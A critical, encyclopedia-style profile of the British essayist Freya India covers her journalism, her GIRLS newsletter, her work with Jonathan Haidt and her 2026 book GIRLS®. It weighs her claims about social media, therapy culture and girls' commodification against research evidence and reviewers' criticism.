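# Freya India: British writer on technology and girlhood

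## From freelance articles to After Babel and a first book

Freya India (born 1999) is a British essayist who writes about how phones, social media, therapy culture and AI companions affect girls and young women. She runs GIRLS, a newsletter with more than 50,000 subscribers, and is a staff writer for After Babel, the newsletter of the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Her first book, *GIRLS®* (2026), argues that young women of her generation have turned from people into products. Her generation, Gen Z, was born from about 1997 to 2012 and was the first to go through adolescence with smartphones and social media.

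India draws on her own memories, what other young people post online, and other people's statistics. She is not a researcher or clinician, so how far to trust her depends a good deal on how she came to the subject, who supported her work, and what she thinks she can know.

### Early journalism

India dates the start of her writing about women and girls to 2021. She told the podcaster Chris Williamson in a 2026 interview, transcribed in summaries.pages.dev's *The Extreme Crisis of Young Women*, that she had felt anxious and wanted to find out why, and that the resulting book took her five or six years. RealClearBooks' *The Internet and Its Discontents* (2026) quotes a similar account from the book. In *Freya India*, an interview with the conservative magazine The European Conservative, she added that the Covid lockdown gave her time to think. Until then she had used therapy advice, meditation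 and affirmations to cope, which helped a little.

Some of her first essays appeared in Areo, an online magazine, where she wrote for the British author Helen Pluckrose. Haidt names two of them in his preface to India's *Algorithms Hijacked My Generation. I Fear For Gen Alpha*. *My Generation Isn't Suffering Enough* was about antifragility, the idea that some things, including children, need a certain amount of stress to grow strong. Haidt had emphasized the same idea in his own book *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). In the other essay, India asked whether OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual images, was a good way for women to use their sexual power.

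She also wrote for the Spectator, a conservative British weekly, where her articles typically treated a celebrity, an app or a new statistic as a symptom of a wider social problem. *What does Gen Z have against motherhood?* contrasted the model Naomi Campbell's delight in her baby daughter with figures showing that half of women in England and Wales were childless at 30, up from 18 per cent in 1971. *The death of the tweenager* looked back to the 1990s, when bands and magazines catered to girls of nine to thirteen as a distinct group, and argued that girls now skip that stage and copy older influencers. In *Adele and the strange glamorisation of divorce*, from May 2022, she objected to the press celebrating the singer's divorce as self-empowerment, and noted that Adele sold necklaces that read "divorced".

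A necklace like that would fit easily into the later book, and so would Snack, a dating app that let users leave bad reviews of people who stopped replying to them. She wrote about both in the same period, some years before she developed her theory.

Her other outlets span the political spectrum. According to her Swift Press author page, *Freya India*, she has written since graduating for the left-wing weekly New Statesman, the comment site UnHerd and the Independent newspaper, as well as the Spectator. She also wrote an article for the online magazine Quillette with William Costello, a psychology researcher.

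### GIRLS

None of this work earned her a living. When the comedians Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster first invited her onto their interview show, TRIGGERnometry, she had a part-time job in a café and was cleaning its toilets. She recalled this when she returned to the show in February 2026, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). The notes to the first interview from TRIGGERnometry describe her as a 23-year-old freelance writer, which dates it to 2022 or 2023, and already direct listeners to her newsletter.

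GIRLS, subtitled "Girlhood in the Modern World", runs on Substack, a platform that lets writers email their work to subscribers and charge for some or all of it. This appeals to freelancers because they don't need an editor to accept each piece, and they keep the readers who sign up. Best of AI's *We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends* (2023) is dated 19 September 2023, and by then India had used GIRLS to publish an essay on customisable chatbot partners and what they might do to women's self-esteem. Haidt wrote that the essay haunted him.

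Her most popular piece, *You Don't Need To Document Everything*, followed on 16 January 2024. It urged readers to stop sharing their lives with strangers for so little in return. By the autumn of 2025, the front page of *GIRLS* showed 13,087 likes for it and 8,697 for *Nobody Has A Personality Anymore*, from June 2025. No other piece on that page had many more than 1,000, and several had fewer than 200. Likes are a crude measure, but the gap suggests that these two essays reached far beyond her regular readers and probably brought in many of the new ones. She announced her 50,000th subscriber on 15 September 2025.

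She did this without publishing very much. HowTheLightGetsIn, a British festival of ideas where she spoke in 2024, billed GIRLS as a weekly, but an undated entry in Reletter's newsletter directory listed 64 issues in all, with the latest four roughly a month apart. The same entry ranked GIRLS 129th among Substack's free culture newsletters and 231st among the paid ones.

### Work with Jonathan Haidt

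Haidt teaches at New York University. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that in the early 2010s a childhood built around phones replaced one built around play, and that this caused much of the rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among teenagers. The book became a bestseller and the basis of a campaign for phone-free schools, delayed access to social media and more unsupervised play. Other researchers accept that many of the trends are real but dispute how much phones contributed to them.

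Pluckrose introduced India to Haidt in October 2021. India wanted to talk about a book she was thinking of writing, and Haidt wanted to hear what young women were encountering online. Two years later, Haidt and his chief researcher, Zach Rausch, looked for young writers for a series in After Babel. India's first essay there came out on 10 November 2023, according to the series page, *Voices of Gen Z*.

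That essay was *Algorithms Hijacked My Generation*, and its central image is a conveyor belt. A recommendation algorithm, the software that picks what a user sees next, shows her more of whatever she lingers on. India argued that because negative and extreme posts hold attention best, a girl who pauses over a picture of someone else's nose can move by small steps from an editing app to advertisements for surgery. She described the same progression in mental health content, from frank conversations about anxiety to videos telling viewers that they are ill. She did not claim that algorithms explain every such trend. She advised parents to keep children off social media until at least 16, as Haidt does.

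By then Haidt had quoted her in the chapter on girls in *The Anxious Generation*. On 22 April 2024, a few weeks after the book appeared, he announced that she had joined the core team at AnxiousGeneration.com, the campaign's website, and would write an essay each month. Rausch had asked her to explain why she cared about the movement. She responded with *A Time We Never Knew*, an essay on anemoia, or nostalgia for a time one has not lived through. It described the comments that people her age and younger leave under videos of American high schools in the 1990s. One video had drawn nearly 30,000 comments. A 15-year-old wrote that the idea of a real childhood was now gone, and India called the feeling grief.

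In a postscript, Haidt wrote that his dispute with other researchers was about numbers, but that qualitative evidence also counts as evidence about causes, and he called India "an eyewitness to the abduction of childhood". He is partly right. Testimony can show how a harm might come about, which a survey of screen time often can't. But people who comment on a nostalgic video are self-selected, so even 30,000 of them reveal little about how the rest of their generation feels. Haidt saw part of this problem and invited members of Gen Z who disagreed to write for him. He reported that an earlier search by a colleague had found almost no one willing to defend a childhood on phones, but that is weak evidence too, because the search was run from a newsletter known for the opposite view.

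According to her speaker page at the Institute of Art and Ideas in London, India was a staff writer at After Babel while her book was still forthcoming. She published *The Mass Trauma of Porn* there in June 2025. Another of her After Babel essays, from early 2026, set out what she wants to do as a writer and led to her next post.

### The book and the American press

She had to disappear for a while to finish *GIRLS®*. She said on TRIGGERnometry that she could not also be tweeting and posting videos of herself, and that she thought the pressure to be seen achieving things pushes people her age away from long projects.

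The project had also changed since 2021. India told Kisin that at the time of her first TRIGGERnometry interview she was describing a generation falling apart, as Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge were doing with figures on anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide. She calls the book the second part of that story, about what the same generation was remade into.

Swift Press published the book in Britain on 26 February 2026, the date given three days earlier in *Freya India* (Triggernometry, 2026). Henry Holt published the American edition on 5 May, with the subtitle *Generation Z and the Commodification of Everything*. The book mixes memoir with research and offers no programme of reform. India told The European Conservative that she found it an anticlimax when a book described something horrific and then advised the reader to turn her phone screen grey. She said that at 18 she would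 not have been persuaded by a book that told her what to do. Her campaigning essays for After Babel, by contrast, end with instructions to parents and children. She seems to have wanted the book to get young women to recognise themselves in it.

Her first book had a divided reception, which India discussed in her first essay as a contributing writer for the Free Press, an American news and opinion site. In *I'm Not a Soldier in the Battle of the Sexes*, published on 1 May 2026, she argued that the press will accept only men as an explanation for young women's unhappiness. The Free Press had already reprinted her After Babel essay on writing. She has also written for the Washington Post. *Don't Let AI Teach Young People About Romance*, from the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University in Utah, quotes her article on AI romance.

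She has also kept writing for British outlets. In *How iPhones became birth control*, dated 13 June 2026 in The Spectator Australia, she wrote about a study by the economists Caitlin Myers and Ezekiel Hooper, who followed the iPhone's spread across the United States and linked it to between 33 and 52 per cent of the fall in the country's fertility from 2007 to 2011. She used the same method as she had on Adele and Snack, but this time started from an economics paper.

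### What she claims to know

Early in the book, India tells her readers that she is "not an expert or an academic" but a woman in her twenties. RealClearBooks' *Girls Are in Crisis. Alarmism Won't Help* (2026) treats this passage as the basis for nearly the whole book. India goes on to say that she can write confidently about few subjects, but that she has reported on this one for three years and knows it intimately. On TRIGGERnometry, she asked what anyone can be an expert on at 26, ruled out the tax system and how to run the country, and was left with the feelings she had while growing up as a girl online.

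Her own experience is good authority on some matters. She can report things that no dataset records very well, such as what it was like to be at school when pupils used Ask.fm, a site for anonymous questions, to rank the girls with the worst bodies, and to know that a girl named there could not remove her name.

Her experience also has limits, some of which she acknowledges. She told Williamson that the book is about women in the English-speaking world, particularly those who grew up in liberal surroundings, as she did. When critics object that she writes as a white, heterosexual woman, she replies that they would object more, and rightly, if she claimed to know what black women feel. She also thinks she had it easier than younger girls do. She had a phone at 11, but the algorithms were introduced gradually during her teens, whereas an 11-year-old girl today is exposed to them all at once.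 She worries most about these younger girls, but like any other reporter, she has to write about them without having shared their experience.

Generalizing from her own experience to her generation's is harder for India because it requires statistics. She openly credits Haidt with laying the foundation for many of the book's statistics, and he presents her as a witness to what his statistics describe. There is nothing improper in this, but it means that the two do not independently confirm each other. *GIRLS®* vividly describes how phones could be the cause, but a reader who doubts that Haidt's figures show that they are will still need other evidence.

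## Girls as products: her central argument and its critics

India agrees with Haidt that phones, social media and algorithms harmed her generation. But in the introduction to *GIRLS®* (excerpted at length in Muehlenberg, 2026, *Freya India on Girls*), she calls them only the machinery of something larger, "the mass commodification of girls". By this she means that girls come to package, display and rate themselves and one another as goods.

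India argues that a girl today markets herself as a product. She chooses a photograph, edits it, posts it for an audience, treats the likes as a measure of its value, and tries to make the next one sell better. Long before Instagram, women complained that advertisers made them feel inadequate in order to sell them things, and that men treated them as objects. India accepts both complaints, but the woman in the first is still a customer, and the woman in the second has not arranged for men to stare at her.

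This is harder to distinguish from objectification than she suggests. *21st-century girls* (2026), a review in the British monthly Prospect, recalls *Ways of Seeing*, in which the critic John Berger argued that women learn to watch themselves as men watch them. Social media added numbers, a lasting record and a much larger audience.

"Product" also has two meanings here. Platforms sell advertisers access to girls' attention for money, and company accounts can show those sales. A girl who tidies up her Instagram page usually earns nothing, and calling her a product describes how she thinks about herself, which company accounts can't show.

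In *Transcript*, India told the journalist Tara Henley that she found the idea while working in the café. She drew mind maps of whatever made her most anxious and noticed an industry behind each thing. This is a good way to find a theme for a book, but it is weaker as evidence because almost everything people care about has an industry attached.

### The argument in five steps

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

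1. Adolescent girls have always worried about their looks, friendships, status and future.
2. Social media makes these worries public and puts numbers on them.
3. Recommendation algorithms pick up a girl's worries from what she lingers on, and show her more of the same.
4. Companies sell her remedies that leave her dissatisfied and ready to buy again.
5. She learns to see herself, and then other girls, as goods.

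Facetune, a photo-editing app that India used throughout her teens, illustrates all five. The example begins with a girl who dislikes her nose, as some girls always have. India's mother told her that her worries were just girlhood. India told Henley that her mother was right, though she felt there was something new that she couldn't get across.

The girl then joins Instagram, where her friends' faces have started to look perfect. In The Singju Post's transcript of the TRIGGERnometry interview, India says that she was painfully shy but felt she wouldn't exist if she didn't post selfies. So she smoothed her skin and reshaped her features by hand, and the edited pictures did better than unedited ones. Sometimes she hit the Undo button by accident and would "see the real me flash up, and feel repulsed", she writes in a passage that The Gospel Coalition quotes. Her testimony is most valuable here,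 because she knows what it did to her to compare herself with an improved version of herself, rather than with models as earlier girls had. She also cites a figure that 85 per cent of girls had altered pictures of themselves online by 2021, which suggests that the habit, at least, was common.

The conveyor belt that India described in *Algorithms Hijacked My Generation* started in 2016, when Instagram began to replace its chronological feed with a ranked one and girls began to see beautiful strangers alongside their friends. Software built to keep people watching will feed a girl's worry about her nose whether or not anyone at the company knows about it or means her harm.

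India sometimes claims more than this. She said on TRIGGERnometry that Facebook tracks whether a user types a word like "worthless" and then sends an advertisement. A document leaked in 2017 did describe to advertisers how Facebook could tell when teenagers felt that way, but the company said it offered no tool for targeting people by their emotional state. Henley raised another example from the book, in which a former Facebook executive says the platform detected when users deleted selfies and immediately showed them beauty advertisements. If true, this would be strong evidence of deliberate exploitation, but it is one insider's account.

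Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that users shape their feeds through their own choices. India answers in the same essay that people have some agency, but that a 12-year-old is no match for a giant corporation using advanced AI to manipulate her. The two claims are partly compatible, because a feed can follow a girl's choices and still be bad for her if what she can't help looking at makes her miserable.

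In the fourth step, the girl moves from editing apps to cosmetic procedures. Facetune marketed editing as a kind of liberation, tweeting for International Women's Day in 2018 that selfie editing could be a powerful form of self-expression. India believes that editing faces on a screen drove demand for changing them physically. She cites Molly-Mae Hague, a British influencer who had fillers and later said she was terrified of her old pictures.

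This is the weakest part of her argument, because a fashion for a certain kind of face could increase both editing and surgery without either causing the other. If 85 per cent of girls edit their photographs, the great majority of them never have surgery. Even a favourable review, Fairer Disputations' *Systemic Problems Can Have Individual Solutions*, objects that India tends to pick the most extreme cases, such as women who have ribs removed to narrow their waists. Some extreme posts may also be fake. Christianity Today's *Gen Z Women Are Not Commodities* (2026) describes a video of a woman holding up a bag of what she said were her own ribs, which plastic surgeons attributed to Photoshop and takeaway barbecue.

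India says younger girls can now ask an AI assistant in Facetune for a curvier body or a different face, and the app produces it. India had to find and correct each fault herself, which was tedious and somewhat limited how much she changed. The fakes have also become harder to spot. When India was younger, waving a hand in front of the face could make a filter glitch, but a girl can now film a whole video of herself as somebody else.

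By the end of this process, India argues, the girl judges others in the same way, by their likes and followers, and uses friends as props in her own pictures. The American Conservative's *Did Social Media Kill Girlhood?* calls this probably the strongest point in the book, but faults the evidence for it because India quotes girls' posts without interviewing the girls who wrote them. If posts are packaging, as she says, they are a poor guide to what the girls think.

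### Whether social media caused the decline

India's memories can support the claim that Facetune made her feel worse, but not that her generation is "falling apart". For that she relies on the kind of survey figures that Haidt and Twenge had already assembled. The most striking is that nearly one in three American teenage girls seriously considered suicide in 2021, up from 19 per cent a decade earlier and double the rate for boys.

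The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs the survey, found 24 per cent in 2019 and 27 per cent in 2023. The figure did rise before Covid, but more than half of the increase India cites came between 2019 and 2021, and some of it has since reversed. A reader who sees only the two endpoints would blame phones for much that the pandemic may have caused.

Haidt and Twenge's main evidence is that distress rose in several countries as smartphones and Instagram spread, and that it rose more among girls, who use social media more than boys do. Critics reply that teenagers may turn to their phones because they are unhappy, and that the correlation between use and distress is small.

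India's chronology makes her case harder to defend. She describes Instagram as fairly benign when she joined at about 12, and dates its ranked feed to 2016. The decline she wants to explain had started several years earlier, so Instagram's algorithm can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Likes, edited selfies and constant comparison with friends came early enough to be possible causes.

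Some of the best recent evidence of harm comes from an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). Before the 2020 American election, they paid people to deactivate their accounts for either one week or six, assigned at random. Among more than 15,000 Instagram users, the six-week group scored 0.041 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the improvement.

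Because users were randomly assigned, the break itself very probably caused the difference, which appeared in the group India writes about. But the effect was tiny. If 100 users were lined up by how they felt, it would move someone in the middle up by less than two places. If distress follows a bell curve, a rise from 19 to 30 per cent in the share of girls beyond a fixed threshold requires a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations, nearly nine times as large. The two measures differ, so this comparison is only rough.

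On the other side, a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, in a study announced in January 2026. The researchers found no evidence that girls or boys who spent more time on social media went on to have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. These pupils were much closer in age to the girls India worries about than Allcott's adults were. But yearly questionnaires can miss harm that comes and goes within weeks, and hours of use give little indication of whether a girl spent them messaging a friend or looking at noses.

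Neither study tests what happens when everyone joins at once. A girl who deactivates Instagram for six weeks still goes to school with girls who haven't, and may miss out on their plans. In his postscript to India's *A Time We Never Knew*, Haidt calls this a collective action trap, meaning that a child who leaves alone loses out, even if all would gain by leaving together. If he is right, experiments on individuals understate the damage. The argument is reasonable, but it can also be used to explain away almost any small result, and it needs support from studies of whole schools or towns.

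In March 2026 a jury found Meta responsible for knowingly creating features that were harmful and addictive for the 20-year-old woman who brought the case, according to Chicago Review of Books' *Exhaustive Research Gets Exhausting in "Girls®"*. That verdict concerns only one user. Instagram may seriously harm some girls, have little effect on most, and explain only part of the national trend. This would support India's account of her own adolescence without confirming what she says about her generation.

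### What is in the book, and what reviewers made of it

*GIRLS®* has six chapters between its introduction and conclusion. "Filtered" is about looks, "Diagnosed" about mental health, "Documented" about life lived for an audience, "Disconnected" about family, friends and community, "Detached" about sex and romance, and "Empowered" about the search for fulfilment. According to Christianity Today, India opens each chapter with a story, often a description of a short video, and asks how things came to this. She then discusses apps, data and quotations before offering some commentary and encouragement.

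Even sympathetic reviewers tired of the book's format. By the last chapter, the Fairer Disputations reviewer felt they were reading many of the same points for the sixth time. Jewish Journal's *When Everything Becomes a Product Including Girlhood* criticized the book's "repetitive data syndrome". Moore liked the book, but in *We have absolutely everything, except the few things humans need* she described an onslaught of statistics and horror stories. An extract from The Times's review on the aggregator Book Marks praises India's prose but finds that what works in a newsletter starts to weaken at book length.

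Christianity Today counted 85 pages of endnotes, but many of the notes cite TikTok and YouTube videos. These citations show that someone posted a video, not how many girls watched it or whether they believed it.

In a publisher's endorsement, the journalist Derek Thompson praises India's "terrific reporting", but Mavuram (2026), in a hostile review for the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, complains that India neither talked to young women directly nor put questions to the companies she accuses. On Audible's page for the book, Haidt calls her explanation "far more compelling and compassionate than a thousand studies". He also publishes India, so his praise is not independent. Even a compelling explanation can be wrong, so hers still needs to be tested with studies.

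Several reviewers thought the book left out the girls who are fine. The American Conservative's reviewer, born in late 1997, didn't get a smartphone until college and now has a mortgage and two children. She objects to India's use of "we" for a whole generation, as when India says it never had neighbours to practise kindness on. The complaint is fair, because the book moves so easily from "I" to "we". But getting a smartphone so late makes the reviewer unusual for Gen Z, and if anything her case fits India's theory.

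India answered the charge of nostalgia before the book came out. In *A Time We Never Knew* she lists what she grieves for, including waiting to play a new record, looking forward to a trip to the cinema, and being free to make mistakes without being filmed. She admits that the 1990s weren't all bliss and that she may be naive, but argues that her generation, unlike older people who miss their own youth, misses somebody else's. Prospect warns against being sentimental about institutions, such as marriage, that women fought for the right to opt out of. India's argument explains why her generation's nostalgia is unusual, but it doesn't show that the past was better. The teenagers who feel this nostalgia know the 1990s from videos of selected good moments, a kind of selection that India usually distrusts.

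Reviewers who wanted more economics had a stronger case. Kirkus Reviews found strangely little political, economic or historical context. Chicago Review of Books wanted her to engage with Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique*, which in 1963 described how marketers treated housewives as consumers in constant need of improvement. Mavuram argues that India is harsher on divorce, casual sex and the decline of religion than on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She adds that the American divorce rate has fallen by nearly half since the 1990s. A falling rate doesn't easily explain distress that began to rise in the early 2010s, though divorce may still harm children.

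*Prospect* reviewed India's book alongside Zoe Strimpel's *Good Slut*, which presents a more basic disagreement. Strimpel holds that markets freed women by letting them earn, spend and live alone, and that browsing and buying give them a private space for fantasy. *Prospect* mostly sides with India. Its reviewer doubts that a girl chooses freely when an "everything market" rewards her for meeting tastes that are already fixed. But Strimpel's point still limits India's argument, because a woman can sell her work, and even her image, on terms that leave her better off. India therefore needs to say which kinds of selling do the damage. Her best answer is that age matters, because a 12-year-old has not yet formed the self she is putting on display.

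Jewish Journal asks where the parents were, since somebody took these 12-year-olds to the cosmetics shop or handed over a credit card. India is gentler with the parents. She said on TRIGGERnometry that her mother did not know Instagram had changed from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and many parents expected the technology to make their children friendlier and more connected.

Critics most often object to India's remedies. She advises girls to delete the apps, keep more of their lives private, spend time on real relationships, take care of others, and notice when they are treating themselves like products. She also urges them to find faith, though not necessarily religious faith. Publishers Weekly wanted demands for systemic change, and Chicago Review of Books thought that telling girls to say no put the burden back on young people raised on Instagram. Fairer Disputations defends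 her, arguing that the harm is spiritual, emotional and intellectual, and that policy can't address harm of that kind.

India's wish to avoid lecturing her readers is a good reason for the tone of the ending, but it doesn't answer the objection. She argues elsewhere that a child can't hold out against a corporation. If that is true, advice to notice and resist will mostly help older readers, who need it least. Her essays for After Babel handle this better because they ask parents to act.

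She has some evidence that young people can leave the apps by themselves. Jewish Journal reports that the book ends by citing large drops in the use of face filters and dating apps, and in online participation generally. If those drops last, they will also help test her theory, since girls' mental health should improve as they stop using the apps if she is right.

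## Therapy culture, fear of relationships and her politics

India argues that girls take their worries to companies that exploit them because the people they might once have asked had already withdrawn. Parents separated or worked longer hours, neighbours stopped talking to each other, and religious faith declined. Companies then sold "substitutes" for what had gone. Influencers replaced friends, and relationship forums on Reddit replaced a parent's advice about boys.

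In The Singju Post's transcript of the TRIGGERnometry interview, India adds that her generation can't tell the difference because it never had the originals. Unlike someone who moved from a close neighbourhood to Instagram, a girl who first met the word "community" online has nothing to compare it with. India says many parents thought it was kind to stay neutral about right and wrong, but "if you don't teach your daughter what she's worth, Instagram will."

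The idea makes sense of a lot, but it is hard to test. If a young woman says her online friends are real friends, India can reply that the woman has never known better, and nothing she says in response could count against the idea.

### Therapists as stand-in parents

India's most concrete examples are advertisements for BetterHelp and Talkspace, American companies that connect clients with therapists online, including by text message. In a BetterHelp advertisement she described on TRIGGERnometry, a father suggests a walk in the sun, his daughter stares at the camera, and a caption calls the advice unhelpful. Others in the series portray friends the same way. In a Talkspace advertisement, a girl asks a boy whether he wants to talk about his crush or his maths test. He doesn't, so she suggests that he text his therapist.

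India interprets both companies as saying that family and friends can't help because they aren't professionals. That is a fair reading of the BetterHelp series, but it fits the Talkspace advertisement less well, because in it the friend offers to listen and the boy turns her down.

In her essay *Therapists Are Not Parents*, written before the book came out, India argues that many young people use therapy to simulate a family. She quotes Talkspace telling its followers "We're proud of you" and BetterHelp offering "reparenting therapy" to people whose own parents fell short. She also cites figures showing that one in four Gen Z adults (31 per cent of the women) went to therapy as teenagers, compared with 10 per cent of Gen X and 4 per cent of baby boomers. She suspects that family breakdown explains the rise, and that many of these teenagers needed a dependable adult more than a therapist.

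Her figures don't fit that explanation very well. Gen X grew up when American divorce was near its peak, yet only a tenth of them had therapy as teenagers. India partly anticipates this objection, writing that earlier families broke up too, but nobody had so many replacements to offer the children. If so, the difference is the larger supply of therapy, which could also mean that teenagers who would once have gone without help now get it.

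### Traits and disorders

In *Nobody Has A Personality Anymore*, India criticises therapy-speak, the use of clinical terms for ordinary feelings and traits. She writes that people who are always late are now said to have ADHD, when their families might once have called them lovably forgetful. A shy girl is called autistic, and a generous woman is called a "people-pleaser". India believes this makes girls unhappy by teaching them to search themselves for symptoms. Her grandparents, married for six decades, could hardly say why they chose each other, and she envies them for it.

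She supports this with a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of Gen Z girls called mental health challenges an important part of their identity, against 27 per cent of baby-boomer men. The comparison mixes a gap between generations with a gap between the sexes.

On TRIGGERnometry she cited a 787 per cent rise in autism between 1998 and 2018, and argued that if awareness were the cause, the numbers should have levelled off by now. But the figure counts new diagnoses recorded in Britain each year, including those of adults whose autism doctors had missed in childhood, so better awareness could keep it rising for a long time.

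The most serious objection to this is that diagnosis and treatment help many people. In a Swedish study published in the BMJ in 2025, Le Zhang and colleagues followed nearly 150,000 people newly diagnosed with ADHD. Those who started medication had a 17 per cent lower rate of suicidal behaviour and a 12 per cent lower rate of transport accidents than those who didn't. The researchers did not assign the treatment at random, but took considerable care to make the groups comparable. For some of these people, being told they were lovably forgetful instead of being diagnosed would have been dangerous. India concedes that diagnosis brings relief to young people who can't function, "but fewer than we think", though she doesn't estimate how many.

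Some evidence supports her suspicion that awareness produces false cases. In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They suggested that awareness campaigns help some people recognize an illness, but lead others to interpret mild distress as a disorder and then behave in ways that make it worse, such as avoiding whatever makes them nervous. India describes the same process when she says that joining a social anxiety forum would have been the worst thing for her at 14.

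Dasha Sandra and colleagues tested part of this in a randomized trial published in 2025. Among just over 200 young adults who did not have ADHD, those given a workshop on the condition became more likely to believe they had it, although their symptoms hadn't changed. In an Australian trial from 2023, more than 1,000 teenagers took either ordinary lessons or a course in managing emotions. Those who took the course ended up more anxious and depressed, and on worse terms with their parents.

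So awareness can mislead people and lessons in mental health can do harm, but this doesn't show how much of the rise in diagnoses is false, since a doctor normally has to agree with the patient. Distress has also risen on measures that don't mention disorders. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, by the economists Myers and Hooper (2026), reports American survey data in which the share of people aged 20 to 24 in serious distress rose from 2.6 per cent in 2007 to 7.4 per cent in 2024. The survey asks how often people feel, for example, hopeless or worthless. People may have become readier to admit such feelings, but that is unlikely to explain a near-tripling.

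In *The Self and the Soul*, a written dialogue with the essayist N.S. Lyons published in The Upheaval, India says that girls' distress is real and that an industry profits from medicalizing it. She distinguishes therapy from therapy culture. When people tell her that therapy was valuable to them, she answers that they probably mean regular meetings in person, while her generation thinks of emailing a therapist, then of texting one at any hour, and now of a chatbot. She adds that if everyone needs therapy, people with severe problems will find it harder to get.

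This distinction is useful, and the point about access is probably her best reply to the objection. But she doesn't always keep to the distinction. *Therapists Are Not Parents* says that human therapists are "already a concern", and its figures on teenage therapy do not separate weekly appointments from apps.

### Fear of relationships

India thinks therapy culture has also changed how young women approach love. She told TRIGGERnometry that young women of her generation fear men, or even hold them in contempt, and try to rule out every possible hurt before they commit. She sees this aversion to risk as a bigger problem for them than depending too much on a man, which much dating advice still warns against. She says she has only ever felt pressure to stay single.

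She blames the advice girls find online. Relationship videos on TikTok list "red flags" and signs that a boyfriend is a narcissist, and some of the girls who watch them have never held a boy's hand. Some influencers give boys similar advice, telling them never to be vulnerable. India also described a graph of a decade of relationship advice on Reddit, in which users increasingly told people to break up and seldom to compromise. People who ask strangers about their relationships may be in worse ones than average, so some of the advice to break up was probably right.

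India also thinks it is a mistake to believe that a woman must heal and learn to love herself before she meets anyone. In her view, people often work themselves out with someone else's help, and women in particular want somebody to depend on. The first claim is persuasive, but she supports the second with little beyond her own temperament, which she describes as introspective and prone to rumination.

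In her interview with The European Conservative, India said that a woman should be strong enough to leave a man who can't live up to her convictions, for example about pornography. A woman can have such firm standards and still take more risks, because having standards doesn't mean expecting betrayal. But a 15-year-old on TikTok may struggle to tell a standard from a red flag, and some warnings protect girls from dangerous men.

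### iPhones and birth rates

India extended the argument to childbearing in her Spectator Australia article on iPhones and birth rates. She called the usual explanations, that phones cause anxiety and replace time together, decent but incomplete. She argued that young women see themselves as products, and that "pregnancy might damage our packaging." Her examples include a TikTok user with 1.6 million followers whose "Free Birth Control" series lists reasons not to have children, such as getting a wider nose. She also thinks women are afraid, and that an online profile feels safer than a partner who could leave.

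She began from the study by Myers and Hooper, who didn't test any of this. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. The economists therefore compared births in 914 counties where the network reached more than 90 per cent of people with births in 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10 per cent.

Births to teenagers fell by 26 per cent in the first group between 2007 and 2011, and by 14 per cent in the second. The covered counties were far more urban, which could explain most of that gap. Myers and Hooper therefore gave extra weight to the uncovered counties that most resembled the covered ones. They did this twice, matching counties once on their populations and once on their earlier trends in births. With these weights, access to the iPhone appeared to reduce births by 4.5 to 8 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent at ages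 20 to 24, with generally smaller effects among older women.

American fertility fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women from 2007 to 2011. If these estimates are applied to the whole country, the iPhone accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 of those births, which is the 33 to 52 per cent that India quotes. Among women under 30, the share is 20 to 35 per cent. The overall figure is higher because it also counts extra births that women over 30 would supposedly have had without the iPhone.

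The study's best evidence comes from two other networks, Verizon and Sprint, which didn't offer the iPhone until 2011. Myers and Hooper found no comparable effect of these networks' coverage on births to young women in 2008 and 2009, so good mobile internet alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

But the comparison depends on very few counties. After the first weighting, the 1,399 uncovered counties carried only as much information as 77 would. Births to younger women in the covered counties also seem to have started falling, relative to the others, in 2006, a year before the iPhone was released. The second method adjusts for this, but the demographer Jenn Dowd objects in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that it had only a few years of earlier data to match. She also points out that the housing crash hit urban areas especially hard in these years. Myers and Hooper controlled for unemployment,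 income, poverty and house prices, which helps, but the crash could still have affected family plans differently in cities. They also found no effect among Black women and couldn't explain why.

Only 5.5 per cent of adults had an iPhone in 2010, according to the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026). Myers and Hooper reply that one phone can affect a whole group of friends, since people who would have met at a party don't become couples if it never happens. By their rough calculation, births among teenage couples in which at least one partner had an iPhone would have to fall by 40 to 56 per cent. The economics blog post *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) finds spillovers that large implausible and concludes that the true effect was modest, if there was one, which seems the safest reading.

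Even if the estimate were exactly right, it would lend little support to India's explanation. The youngest women in the study were 15 in 2011, slightly too old to be Gen Z. Instagram launched in October 2010, too late to affect most of the births in question, and TikTok did not yet exist. Myers and Hooper also think that much of the decline was in unintended births, and fewer accidental teenage pregnancies would not show that young women are rejecting motherhood to protect their looks. India may still be right about women who are now deciding whether to have children, but she needs evidence from them.

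### Her politics

India's views on family and sex are largely conservative. She wants parents to try harder to stay together, thinks children need moral authority, and distrusts casual sex. She told Lyons that progressives removed society's boundaries and then left young women to set and defend their own. In The European Conservative, she blamed a well-meaning liberal suspicion of religion and tradition for leaving "the market, companies, and industries" as the only authority.

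Many on the left would agree with her criticism of those companies. She also criticizes the right, most plainly in the title of her April 2025 essay, *The Right Has Forgotten Feeling*. On TRIGGERnometry, she objected to conservatives who lecture young people about personal responsibility without considering what those young people have never known.

Others have been less hesitant to label her. In *Why I am worried about the rise of Neo-Con women*, a response to an article in which India worried about the rise of liberal young women, Tsantekidou (2024) calls her a conservative and places her among women writers who left progressive politics. The American Prospect introduced its review of *GIRLS®* by saying that India thinks girls "need to turn to the right". The Chicago Review of Books reviewer found a socially conservative thread in the book and suspected that India wouldn't want to call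 herself a feminist, despite her criticism of impossible beauty standards. On the right, The Federalist's review, *How Social Media Created A Lost Generation Of Girls*, praised the book and predicted that radical feminists would hate it.

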